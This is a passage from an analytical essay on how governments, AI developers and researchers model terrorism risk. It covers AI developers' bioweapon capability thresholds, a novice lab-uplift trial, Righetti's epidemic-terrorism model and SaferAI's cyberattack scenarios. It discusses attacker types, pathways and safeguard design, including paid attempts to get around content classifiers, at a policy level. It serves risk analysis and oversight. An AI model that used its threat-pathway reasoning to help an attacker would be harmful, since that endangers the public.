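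GAO's 2011 account suggests that DHS hadn't made the change the committee most wanted. The model still began with a judgement of what terrorists were likely to do, based partly on information from intelligence agencies, and combined this with how vulnerable American cities were. DHS also planned to update its assessments every four years instead of every two, which would save money but give attackers longer to change their plans while officials relied on the old probabilities.

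The Federal Emergency Management Agency, another part of DHS, reduced its reliance on such judgements. The National Research Council reported in 2010 that the agency had cut the weight of threat in some of its grant formulas from 0.20 to 0.10. The agency was concerned that estimates based on known kinds of attack would miss new ones. Giving threat less weight reduces the influence of accurate estimates about terrorists as well as inaccurate ones.

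DHS spent at least $70 million on more than 20 assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks between 2004 and early 2012, according to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012). GAO reviewed 12 plans for responding to such attacks and found that the assessments had directly informed only two. In those cases, planners considered the assessments more accurate than the department's earlier assumptions.

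The material threat assessments were more likely to have influence than DHS's rankings because the Project BioShield Act required HHS to act on them. Once DHS declared an agent a material threat, HHS had to assess how the agent could affect public health and decide whether the country needed medicines against it. The White House directive required DHS to keep producing its rankings, but response planners could ignore them.

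## AI developers and the lone attacker with a virus

Companies that build the most capable AI models rarely know who is using them or why, so they plan around what the models can do. Twelve have published policies for this, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and the first took effect that September. The policies typically set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could make severe harm much more likely unless the company adds safeguards.

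An AI developer's threshold for weapons is in effect a short planning scenario that specifies a type of attacker, some help from the model and the resulting harm. The scenario that has drawn the most attention is a person with a little scientific training using a chatbot to make a dangerous virus. The attacker in these scenarios is someone the developer's model must not help, unlike the attacker in a nuclear regulator's scenario, whom guards must defeat.

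### From a scenario to a safeguard

The steps are easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it after a new model came close to the top threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

OpenAI first decides which dangers to track closely. Each must have an identifiable route by which AI could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The same attacker must have been unable to cause such harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and OpenAI must be able to measure the AI ability that would cause it. Meta's framework partly informed these criteria.

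OpenAI can apply all of the criteria without estimating how likely an attack is, because a danger counts as plausible if someone can describe a route to it. Requiring that a danger be measurable could exclude a serious one that nobody knows how to test. OpenAI keeps a second list for dangers that fail one of the criteria but deserve research, including nuclear and radiological weapons.

Developers then decide what a model would have to do for the scenario to come true. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes analysing the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and setting the threshold at the minimum abilities those paths require. For example, if novices usually fail because they can't work out why an experiment went wrong, the threshold includes the ability to advise them on that. The analysts may consider many pathways, but the published result is one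 or two sentences long.

Companies can't test the scenario directly without helping people make a weapon, so they use substitutes. One is a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, written by the non-profit SecureBio. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts, each answering part of the test, averaged 22%, while recent AI models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. A high score makes it harder to claim that a novice with the model couldn't make a virus, though it doesn't prove that one could. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

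Finally, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep using classifiers (separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers), with exemptions for trusted users. The company also pays people to find ways around the classifiers and protects the model from theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists these safeguards among those Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do.

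The choice of attacker affects which safeguards developers recommend. Google DeepMind recommends security slightly above the second level on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, for models that cross its weapons threshold. It reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model have low to medium resources and, unlike well-organised hackers, are unlikely to be able to steal it. That reasoning would not hold for a state or a well-funded group. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly RAND's fourth level when the threat is a well-resourced team developing a new weapon, though it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

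### The thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's current thresholds took effect in July 2026 and Google DeepMind's in April 2026, while OpenAI's date from April 2025. All the thresholds below cover both chemical and biological weapons, and Google DeepMind's also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | Attacker | Help from the model | Harm | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
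| Anthropic, existing kinds of weapon | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Serious potential for catastrophe | Maintains classifiers, access controls and security |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities | Replaces one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse | Extends those protections to more uses and warns policymakers of the worst pathways |
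| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | More frequent terrorism with known weapons | Requires safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An expert, or a model working without human intervention | Develops a new threat, or completes all the technical work | Possibly millions of deaths | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
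| Google DeepMind, tracked level | People with low to medium resources | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | Significant but not severe | Adds proportionate safeguards and reviews the remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | People with low to medium resources | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | Also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |

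Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen nearly the same attacker for their lower thresholds, someone who isn't a complete beginner. But Anthropic's threshold includes help with using the weapon, while OpenAI's covers only help with creating it. A model that helped only with creating the weapon might therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

For the most dangerous models, OpenAI would stop development, while Anthropic would continue and use its existing kind of protection to cover "the most likely vectors for this threat". Anthropic would therefore have to judge which pathways are most likely, although the threshold contains no probabilities. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its definition of this threshold to more closely match the scenario that concerned it. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the change.

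Google DeepMind's wording is closest to a weighted set of pathways, because its critical level refers to expected harm. When the company reviews the risk that remains after adding safeguards, it may also consider the likelihood of misuse, past incidents and whether other public models offer the same help. But the company doesn't name the reference scenarios or give any numbers in its threshold, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the company is thinking mainly of a virus, a nerve agent or a radioactive device, or how much extra expected harm would be too much.

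The measured uplift also depends on what the company compares the model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a hypothetical world without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, a company can't call its own model harmless just because a rival has released something equally dangerous. Google DeepMind does consider rivals' models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It argues that its release adds little risk if similar models are already available with few safeguards. That is true of each release on its own, but if every company reasoned this way, none would have to act first.

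### An outside assessment of the companies' risk modelling

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve companies' policies for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A Californian law now requires large developers to publish such policies, and the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to supply them to regulators.

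Risk modelling means working out how a danger would turn into harm. The researchers counted it as one of three parts of a broader score for identifying risks, on which the median was 16%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still have scored only 47%.

Most companies scored close to zero on another part, looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified. They tended to begin with fixed categories, such as weapons and hacking, and had no process for finding anything outside them. Such dangers belong in the category that Kaplan and Garrick called "other". All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, so words such as "severe" and "acceptable" remain open to interpretation.

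These scores are better evidence of what the companies put in writing than of how well they model threats. A company may do careful work without publishing it, or fail to keep a commitment it has published. The researchers recorded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they took their criteria from an earlier proposal led by one of their co-authors, Siméon Campos. They also wrote before Anthropic and Google DeepMind issued their 2026 versions. Still, the low score for unknown risks fits how the thresholds work, since a company that tests only for listed dangers is unlikely to notice others.

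### The attackers and weapons that get less attention

The companies may also be giving too much attention to one danger on their lists. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay for TIME, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argued that the companies and the organisations around them concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". Hersman and Nelson welcomed the work on pandemics, but thought it left attacks by states and terrorist groups dangerously under-examined, along with chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread from person to person.

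They argued that a test about pandemic viruses could not replace tests for other threats. Making and using a chemical weapon involves entirely different technical steps, so they wanted separate tests. They complained that some companies publish results on pandemics without saying whether the same models could assist a chemical attack or help make an improvised bomb.

In its rules, OpenAI promises safeguards against both chemical and biological threats, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses the results to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold for either. OpenAI says it does this because biological weapons could do more harm. The potential for greater harm is a good reason to test biology first, but it doesn't show that biological tests measure what a model can do in chemistry.

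The substitution is safe only if models become dangerous in biology at least as early as in chemistry. If one model could help a novice with a chemical weapon and only its successor could help with a virus, a company that tested only biology would release the first model without the safeguards it needed. This matters less once a model has crossed the biological threshold, because OpenAI then has to protect against both. It would still need chemical tests to check whether its classifiers recognise dangerous chemistry requests.

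The criticism is less accurate about the written thresholds. Anthropic's lower threshold includes groups, and its upper one describes a well-funded team with trained scientists. Two months after the essay appeared, Google DeepMind added its tracked level for attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) had already explained that it reserves its critical levels for the threats that need the most rigorous treatment. But none of the six thresholds mentions explosives or names a state as the attacker. Anthropic refers to users backed by leading states, but in a separate threshold for AI that can automate the work of large research teams.

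One reason to leave states out of a threshold based on uplift is that a government that already employs weapons scientists may gain little from a chatbot. It may also be able to build or steal its own model, in which case the companies' usual safeguards, such as refusing requests and banning accounts, would be of little use. But this is a guess about what states lack, and a company can't check it without intelligence on their programmes. Hersman and Nelson similarly noted that companies don't have classified information, while governments don't know enough about the models or about suspicious users. They proposed partnerships in which people with security clearances would study both. OpenAI also accepts that it would have to work with the American government on nuclear threats, partly because so much of the information is classified.

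### Why developers started with novices and viruses

The companies emphasize this scenario for two main reasons. The first is the size of the harm. A virus that spreads could kill people far from the original attack, and OpenAI associates its upper threshold with millions of deaths. The second is the number of people who might become capable of an attack. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was worried models would soon provide "novice uplift", allowing people with limited scientific knowledge to create dangerous weapons.

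Some invented figures show how much these reasons can justify. Suppose that ten novices and one trained group each attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people. AI raises each novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and the group's from 20% to 25%. The additional expected deaths are:

Novices: 10 × 0.009 × 10,000 = 900

Trained group: 1 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 500

The novices' chances have risen tenfold and the trained group's by only a quarter, but the novices add less than twice as many expected deaths as the group. If only five novices tried, they would add 450 expected deaths, and the group would be the bigger concern. A company that looks only at how much a model multiplies an attacker's chances will therefore tend to overrate the threat from novices, whose chances were close to zero to begin with.

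The size of the harm can outweigh this. If the trained group used a chemical weapon that would kill 500 people, AI would add only 25 expected deaths. It would take 36 such groups to match the expected deaths AI adds through the ten novices with a virus. Hersman and Nelson wanted more attention for "more probable AI-enabled threats", but on these grounds a more probable attack deserves priority only if it is common enough to offset its smaller harm. They gave no estimates of how common such attacks are, and the companies' thresholds contain none either.

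Hersman and Nelson also argued for watching the lesser threats because someone who asks an AI model about chemicals or explosives today may be rehearsing for a biological attack later. A company that ignores those requests could miss an early warning. They offered no case of this happening. But it wouldn't have to happen very often to justify some monitoring, because companies already have systems for spotting suspicious users and would mainly have to extend them to cover more kinds of request.

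### The trial with novices

Other critics think the danger from novices with viruses is exaggerated because making a virus depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists pick up in the laboratory and can't easily learn from text. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that turning genetic material into a working virus is not simple. If these critics are right, a novice with excellent written advice may still fail.

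Written tests can't show whether a novice with an AI model could do the lab work. In a Scale AI study described by the Hindustan Times, biology novices using AI models scored 28% on SecureBio's virology questions, while experts averaged 22%. The novices did much worse than the best models did alone, which suggests that they didn't always know what to ask or which answers to trust. Answering a question about a failed experiment is also easier than repeating the experiment successfully.

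Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in February 2026 through Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts. In a laboratory, 153 people with minimal experience of biology attempted tasks relevant to producing a virus. Of these, 77 had help from AI models available in mid-2025, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

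This is the most direct evidence against large novice uplift from those models, but it doesn't exclude a moderate effect. So few people finished that chance could easily hide a real difference. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of producing a statistically significant result. A tenfold increase like the one in the invented example would have been hard to miss.

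Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND analysis, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models. They also found frequent errors, and concluded that a lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding the novices back. They compared newer models as well, and found that the advice had become more accurate by 2026.

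The result from 2025 may therefore be out of date. But better advice doesn't necessarily mean that more novices would finish, and only another trial could show how many would. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that there is a limit to how much text can help a beginner.

Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists (2026) went further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. The trial gives their argument a little support, since five novices completed the core tasks without AI. But more than nine in ten people in both groups failed, and a real attacker would also have to avoid attention and carry out the attack. SecureBio has relevant expertise, but it also wrote a leading test for this danger and so has an interest in people taking the danger seriously.

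### What the trial leaves open about other attackers

The trial compared novices with and without AI on one kind of task. A chemical attack requires different steps, so the failures and the small gap between the groups cannot be generalized to chemical weapons. They also do not show that viruses are less dangerous than chemicals, because nobody ran the same comparison with a chemical task.

The result is an especially poor guide to how much a model would help trained scientists. A novice who receives a plausible but wrong answer may waste days on it, while a scientist may notice the mistake and keep only what is useful. A model that often makes errors could therefore help an expert more than a beginner. But experts need less help to begin with, so we can't tell from the trial alone which group gains more.

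There is some evidence that trained people are a practical concern. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This wording doesn't establish whether they intended to make a weapon, since legitimate research can look similar. The announcement also doesn't show that scientists are a more common threat than novices, because a company's monitoring may be better at detecting technically advanced requests. But it does show that safeguards designed only to stop novices would be too narrow.

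OpenAI has begun to test for more than the novice scenario. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's descriptions of several exploratory evaluations. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it invents methods for computational biology, and OpenAI scores their accuracy and novelty separately. A third, designed by Sequitur Research, measures how much laboratory work the model can complete by itself in a simulation with harmless organisms.

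The first two tests concern the work of trained researchers, and the third measures how far a model could replace them. The tests are more relevant to OpenAI's upper threshold than to its lower one. OpenAI is trying to look beyond known weapons, explaining that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. Turner was writing only about the biological part of the report, so his selection doesn't show how well OpenAI tests chemistry. Like the virology questions, the new tests measure a model's abilities but not how many people would misuse them.

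## Putting probabilities on one AI bioterrorism scenario

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that tests of what an AI model can do often leave out how attackers behave. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, tried to fill that gap for one kind of attack. Righetti asked how much more likely a deliberate epidemic would become if a trial found that AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make an influenza virus.

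Righetti called his scenario "lone wolf epidemic terrorism". In it, one to five people, acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state, make a virus themselves and release it. He defined an epidemic as more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. He chose this scenario for much the same reasons as the AI companies, but he also classified the alternatives, using five kinds of attacker, five kinds of biological agent, four ways of obtaining the agent and four routes to harm. That makes 400 combinations, many of them absurd. His model covers two of them, one for individuals with relevant PhDs and one for individuals without.

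### Six numbers for three groups

The model multiplies six quantities:

Expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with enough money to equip a small laboratory. L is the share of them who could make a known virus under good laboratory conditions, and O is the share of those who could also do it in the real world, where they would have to get materials and avoid the police. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

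Righetti estimated these quantities for three groups of people worldwide. His central figures, before any new help from AI, are roughly as follows.

| Quantity | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Graduates in science, technology, engineering or maths | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, people with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L, could make the virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
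| O, could also do it in the real world | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R, would try each year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| E, release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D, deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The graduates outnumber the PhDs by more than a hundred to one, but in this model the PhDs still account for most of the attacks because they are more likely to try and to succeed. AI could change that if it made even a small share of the graduates capable of an attack.

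### Where the numbers come from

The evidence is best for the first and last quantities. Righetti could estimate the number of people by scaling American degree and wealth statistics up to the world, and the number of deaths from the record of natural pandemics.

Laboratory success is harder to estimate. Righetti found only one explicit published estimate, which gave novices a 0 to 5% chance and highly skilled people 55 to 75%. He also used a survey that asked how the chance of success grows with effort. The median respondent gave graduates a 0.8% chance after three months and 7% after a year. But from past terrorist plots and other evidence, Righetti estimated that only 8% of those willing to spend a month on an attack would persist for a year. To add many successful attackers, an AI model would therefore have to help people who would otherwise give up after three to six months.

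He estimated the chance of real-world success from reference classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to suggest a rate. One database records 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological agent, of which 10 succeeded (21%). Plots to kill American presidents almost always failed, while most of the elaborate heists in another study succeeded, so he used these as lower and upper limits. He then adjusted upwards, since anyone who can master the laboratory work is probably more capable than the average plotter. The report gives the resulting rate for graduates inconsistently, as 50% in the text, 26% in one table and 33% in another, which wrongly labels it as the share who would be caught.

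The rate of attempts depends most on judgement. Righetti counted about two cases in the past thirty years in which science graduates might have switched to an epidemic virus if they had been able to, and converted this to 0.01 attempts per million people per year. A comparison with 32 plots against American presidents gave him 0.1. The second figure looks much too high, because he divided the plots by 400 million person-years. Americans have lived through more than 15 billion person-years since 1945, which would make the rate about 0.002. His final range for graduates, from 0.003 to 0.3, partly allows for this error, but expected deaths are proportional to the rate of attempts, so a tenfold error in the rate produces a tenfold error in expected deaths.

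The probability of an epidemic is the hardest estimate for outsiders to check. Righetti based it largely on private conversations with experts and withheld some of the reasoning because it could help an attacker.

### What the simulation adds

Each of the six numbers has a range, so Righetti combined them using Monte Carlo simulation, the method of repeated random draws that DHS used for its event tree. He ran 100,000 repetitions and reported the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of results. Multiplying all the low ends together, then all the high ends, would have given a range too wide to be useful, because the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

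The simulation shows how uncertain the answer is given the uncertainty in the inputs, provided that the input ranges reflect the real uncertainty and their errors are independent. It adds no evidence about terrorists. Righetti knew that laboratory skill and skill at evading the police are probably correlated, but to keep the model simple he adjusted for this by hand instead of building the correlation in.

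He then changed the inputs to represent future AI systems that pass two tests. The first is a trial in which the share of graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months rises by 10 percentage points. In the second, graduates using AI write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. He raised the laboratory success rate from 1% to 11% for graduates and from 20% to 40% for PhDs. He also doubled the rate of attempts among non-PhDs, because people may be more willing to try something that has become easier. He assumed that nobody would add new safeguards.

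| Estimate | Before new AI help | With both kinds of AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti: people able to make a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Righetti: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Righetti: expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
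| Reviewers: expected deaths per year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely try to cause one. Righetti estimated that if AI could also help identify more dangerous viruses, the chance would rise to 1.3% a year, and expected deaths would rise to 52,000, mainly because each epidemic would kill more people.

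Expected deaths rise much more when two inputs change together than when either changes alone. If laboratory success among graduates rises to 10% and nothing else changes, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million tries each year, but they are no better at it than today, the figure stays below 33,000. If both happen, it exceeds 100,000. A laboratory trial can measure the success rate but not how many graduates try.

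### Why the medians do not multiply

Multiplying the central figures in the first table does not give the totals in the second. Careless rounding explains some of this, but a correct simulation could produce the same mismatch.

Suppose there are only two groups of attackers, and each group's yearly chance of an attack is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. Each median is 0.1%, so the medians add up to 0.2%. But the nine equally likely pairs have sums of 0.02%, 0.11%, 0.11%, 0.2%, 1.01%, 1.01%, 1.1%, 1.1% and 2%, so the median total is 1.01%, about five times the sum of the medians. A similar effect may explain why the three groups' chances in Righetti's figures for attacks add up to 0.5% a year, while the simulated total is 1%.

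He often assumed lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail. A lognormal range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths has a median of 1 million but a mean of about 2.7 million, because a few enormous epidemics pull the average up. The table's figure of 2.5 million deaths is therefore close to a mean, while the headline results are medians.

The figure of 14,000 "expected deaths" is the median of the simulated results, but an expected loss is a mean. If the results are roughly lognormal, a median of 14,000 with that range implies a mean of nearly 60,000, and the figure for today rises from 2,000 to about 8,000. Righetti warned his reviewers that most of the expected damage might come from the tail. Using means instead of medians makes little difference to the sevenfold increase, but it would matter a great deal to someone adding the expected deaths from this pathway to those from others.

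### What the reviewers disagreed about

Eleven people reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Six were subject specialists, whom Righetti picked partly for their differing views, and five were superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Their combined medians, in the table above, are close to Righetti's or somewhat lower. GovAI's web page gives the increase in yearly risk as 0.1% to 0.6%, which matches the reviewers' medians rather than Righetti's.

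The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasoning. They also differed widely. On some questions, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's. Some thought people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to terrorism, and others thought the opposite. One didn't believe AI could solve the technical problems for a lone attacker. Several doubted that O was a useful quantity to estimate.

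The specialists' medians can be hard to compare across questions. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6% a year, but their median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. This doesn't mean that they expected milder epidemics, because the person who gave the median answer to one question may have been far from the median on the other.

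*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a larger survey, whose respondents had not seen Righetti's estimates and so were not anchored by them. The median forecast among its 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities. These figures are similar to Righetti's, but they are for a different event, which requires ten times as many deaths and includes laboratory accidents. Righetti also drew on the survey to set several inputs, so it is only partly an independent check on his estimates.

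For now, panels like these have no good substitute. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that evaluators have no database of biological attacks to consult, and recommends that panels include both biosecurity specialists and people who know biological weapons and biodefence.

Experts' views of how easily novices learn laboratory work are an important input to Righetti's model, and there is now some direct evidence of how accurate those views are. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of the Active Site trial with novices. The median forecast was that 27% of novices would complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without it, but the actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 40% and 30%, although the groups were small.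 An error of this size is a reason to trust experts' views on this input less.

The trial gives no sign that mid-2025 models had reached his laboratory threshold. It doesn't supply a new value for L, because the participants were not trying to build an influenza virus and were given all their materials. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%, when Parry and colleagues told them the result.

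The same forecasters thought the risk would slightly more than double, to 0.7%, if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Righetti's model gives a sevenfold rise for a smaller gain in success, though on a harder task. Part of the gap arises because the forecasters also counted accidents, which a chatbot for novices would barely affect. Righetti also assumed that AI would help PhDs and tempt more people to try. Someone who rejects those two assumptions should expect a smaller increase than his.

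### Comparing the result with a harm threshold

Righetti valued each life at about $8.75 million, so the 12,000 additional deaths a year came to roughly $100 billion. He concluded that AI with these abilities would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The deaths easily exceed OpenAI's threshold of thousands, while the dollar figure is at best at the low end of its "hundreds of billions". But OpenAI's definition sets no minimum likelihood. Every epidemic in Righetti's scenario would kill more than 10,000 people, so each would count as severe even if its probability were one in a billion. His model produces a yearly average, for which OpenAI has set no limit.

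The comparison is still useful because it shows what such a limit would have to specify. A company could decide, for instance, that a model with safeguards in place may add no more than a certain number of expected deaths a year. It could then see which assumptions determine whether the model passes. Righetti published an interactive version where readers can enter their own figures.

As with the event tree for nuclear plants, analysts can also use the model to compare safeguards without a reliable rate of attempts. A measure that halved the chance of real-world success in all three groups would halve expected deaths at any rate of attempts, as long as it did not change that rate.

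### One row of a longer list

All of these ranges describe uncertainty within a single pathway. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, Righetti took one scenario and replaced its single probability and level of damage with distributions. This is more informative than a planning scenario alone, but a weighted set would also need estimates for the other pathways.

Suppose Righetti's estimate of 14,000 expected deaths a year were exactly right. If all other forms of AI-assisted biological attack added 1,000 expected deaths a year, his pathway would account for 93% of the total. If they added 42,000, it would account for 25%. His results give no reason to prefer either figure, and running the simulation more times would not change that.

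Righetti says that anthrax and state programmes need separate analysis, and suggests treating his figure as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems this capable. That is reasonable if he hasn't overestimated the risk from the virus pathway. He left anthrax out because a large-scale attack would probably need a group with more resources than a lone wolf has, not because it would be less deadly. He cites a US government estimate that one aerosol attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, which is comparable to many epidemics. Which pathway poses the greater risk therefore depends largely on how likely each is and how much AI adds to it, and he estimated these only for the virus.

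Because of the missing rows, the model also leaves out displacement. Righetti suggests that many would-be attackers give up on biological weapons because easier methods, such as explosives, are available. If a safeguard made more of them switch, his model would count the fall in deaths from viruses but not any deaths from the other methods.

Filling in the missing rows would require changing the formula as well as the numbers. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) describes a different chain for biological attacks, with six steps from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen. It warns that using one model for every scenario can "undervalue or oversimplify" parts of some scenarios, and that some attacks skip steps.

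This would happen with Righetti's chain. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so E would be close to zero, and the model's estimate would be almost no deaths from an attack that might kill a million people. Much of the difficulty of such an attack is in producing and spreading the agent on a large scale, and the model has no separate term for that. Someone who stole a pathogen would not need the skills that L measures. Multiplying a number of individuals by the share who become radicalised makes little sense for a state programme, because a government decides once and then hires the scientists it needs.

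Treating the links in a chain as independent can also cause errors. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* gives the example of an attacker who chooses a more harmful strain of a food-poisoning bacterium. The strain is harder to obtain, which lowers the chance of success. It would make people sicker, but it might also provoke a stronger public health response, which would limit the damage. Because of interactions like these, and because the data for each step did not exist, the paper favored ranking levels of concern in words over calculating a total. Verbal rankings would avoid false precision but would not show whether a pathway of "medium" concern accounts for a tenth of the expected deaths or half of them.

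## Modelling many routes to AI-assisted cyberattack

Righetti modelled one kind of biological attack in detail. SaferAI, whose researchers scored the AI companies' safety policies, tried to model a wider range of cyberattacks, which are common enough for analysts to have some records to work from. In December 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explained SaferAI's method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, which covered nine scenarios.

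The researchers wanted an alternative to capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do but not how much harm is likely to follow. With their method, a company could say that a model with a certain test score would probably add more than a billion dollars to annual losses, and a regulator could compare that figure with a limit.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The researchers took the attackers from a five-level RAND scale that runs from hobbyists to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They took the targets from government lists of critical sectors, such as banking and health care, and the types of attack from research by Google DeepMind. Five levels of attacker, 16 sectors and seven types of attack make 560 combinations.

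Murray and colleagues narrowed this list by asking which combinations had been common in the past and which were plausible. A hobbyist, for example, is unlikely to attack a well-guarded military target. They also looked for scenarios in which AI might help attackers do something better, more often, or do something new.

When they applied the method, they merged the sectors into four groups and redefined the types of attack, because something like a deceptive email is usually only one step of an attack. They dropped near-duplicates and any scenario in which they expected AI to offer negligible help. Four cybersecurity experts helped them refine the list, and the final version had nine scenarios.

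| Attacker's level | Target | Attack | Estimated effect of the best AI of October 2025 on expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hobbyists) | Organisations with money or valuable data | Fraud by deceptive messages (phishing) | Largest proportional increase |
| 2 | The same | Theft of data for extortion | Increase |
| 2 | The same | Theft of login details for sale | Increase |
| 3 | The same | Forcing online services offline | Increase |
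| 3 | Small businesses | Ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays | Increase |
| 3 | Large businesses | Ransomware | Decrease |
| 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Increase |
| 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Increase |
| 5 (leading states) | Government, defence and communications | Espionage | Decrease |

The researchers chose the nine scenarios partly because they expected AI to help attackers in them. The proportion that showed an increase, seven out of nine, therefore can't be applied to cyberattacks in general.

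Choosing scenarios by history also favours familiar attacks, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that new kinds will probably make up only a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That may be right for a one-year estimate of total damage, but the list is still a poor guide to what AI could newly make possible. If hobbyists never attack a certain kind of industrial plant today, the number of attackers in the model is zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of AI help still gives zero. All nine scenarios also begin with human attackers, so none covers an AI agent that attacks on its own.

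### Four quantities for each scenario

The researchers estimate the expected damage from each scenario as:

Expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

As in an event tree, the chance of success is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the attacker has completed the one before.

Suppose that 200 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year. An attempt has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 20% and 50%, and a successful attack does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is:

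200 × 10 × (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) × $1 million = $100 million

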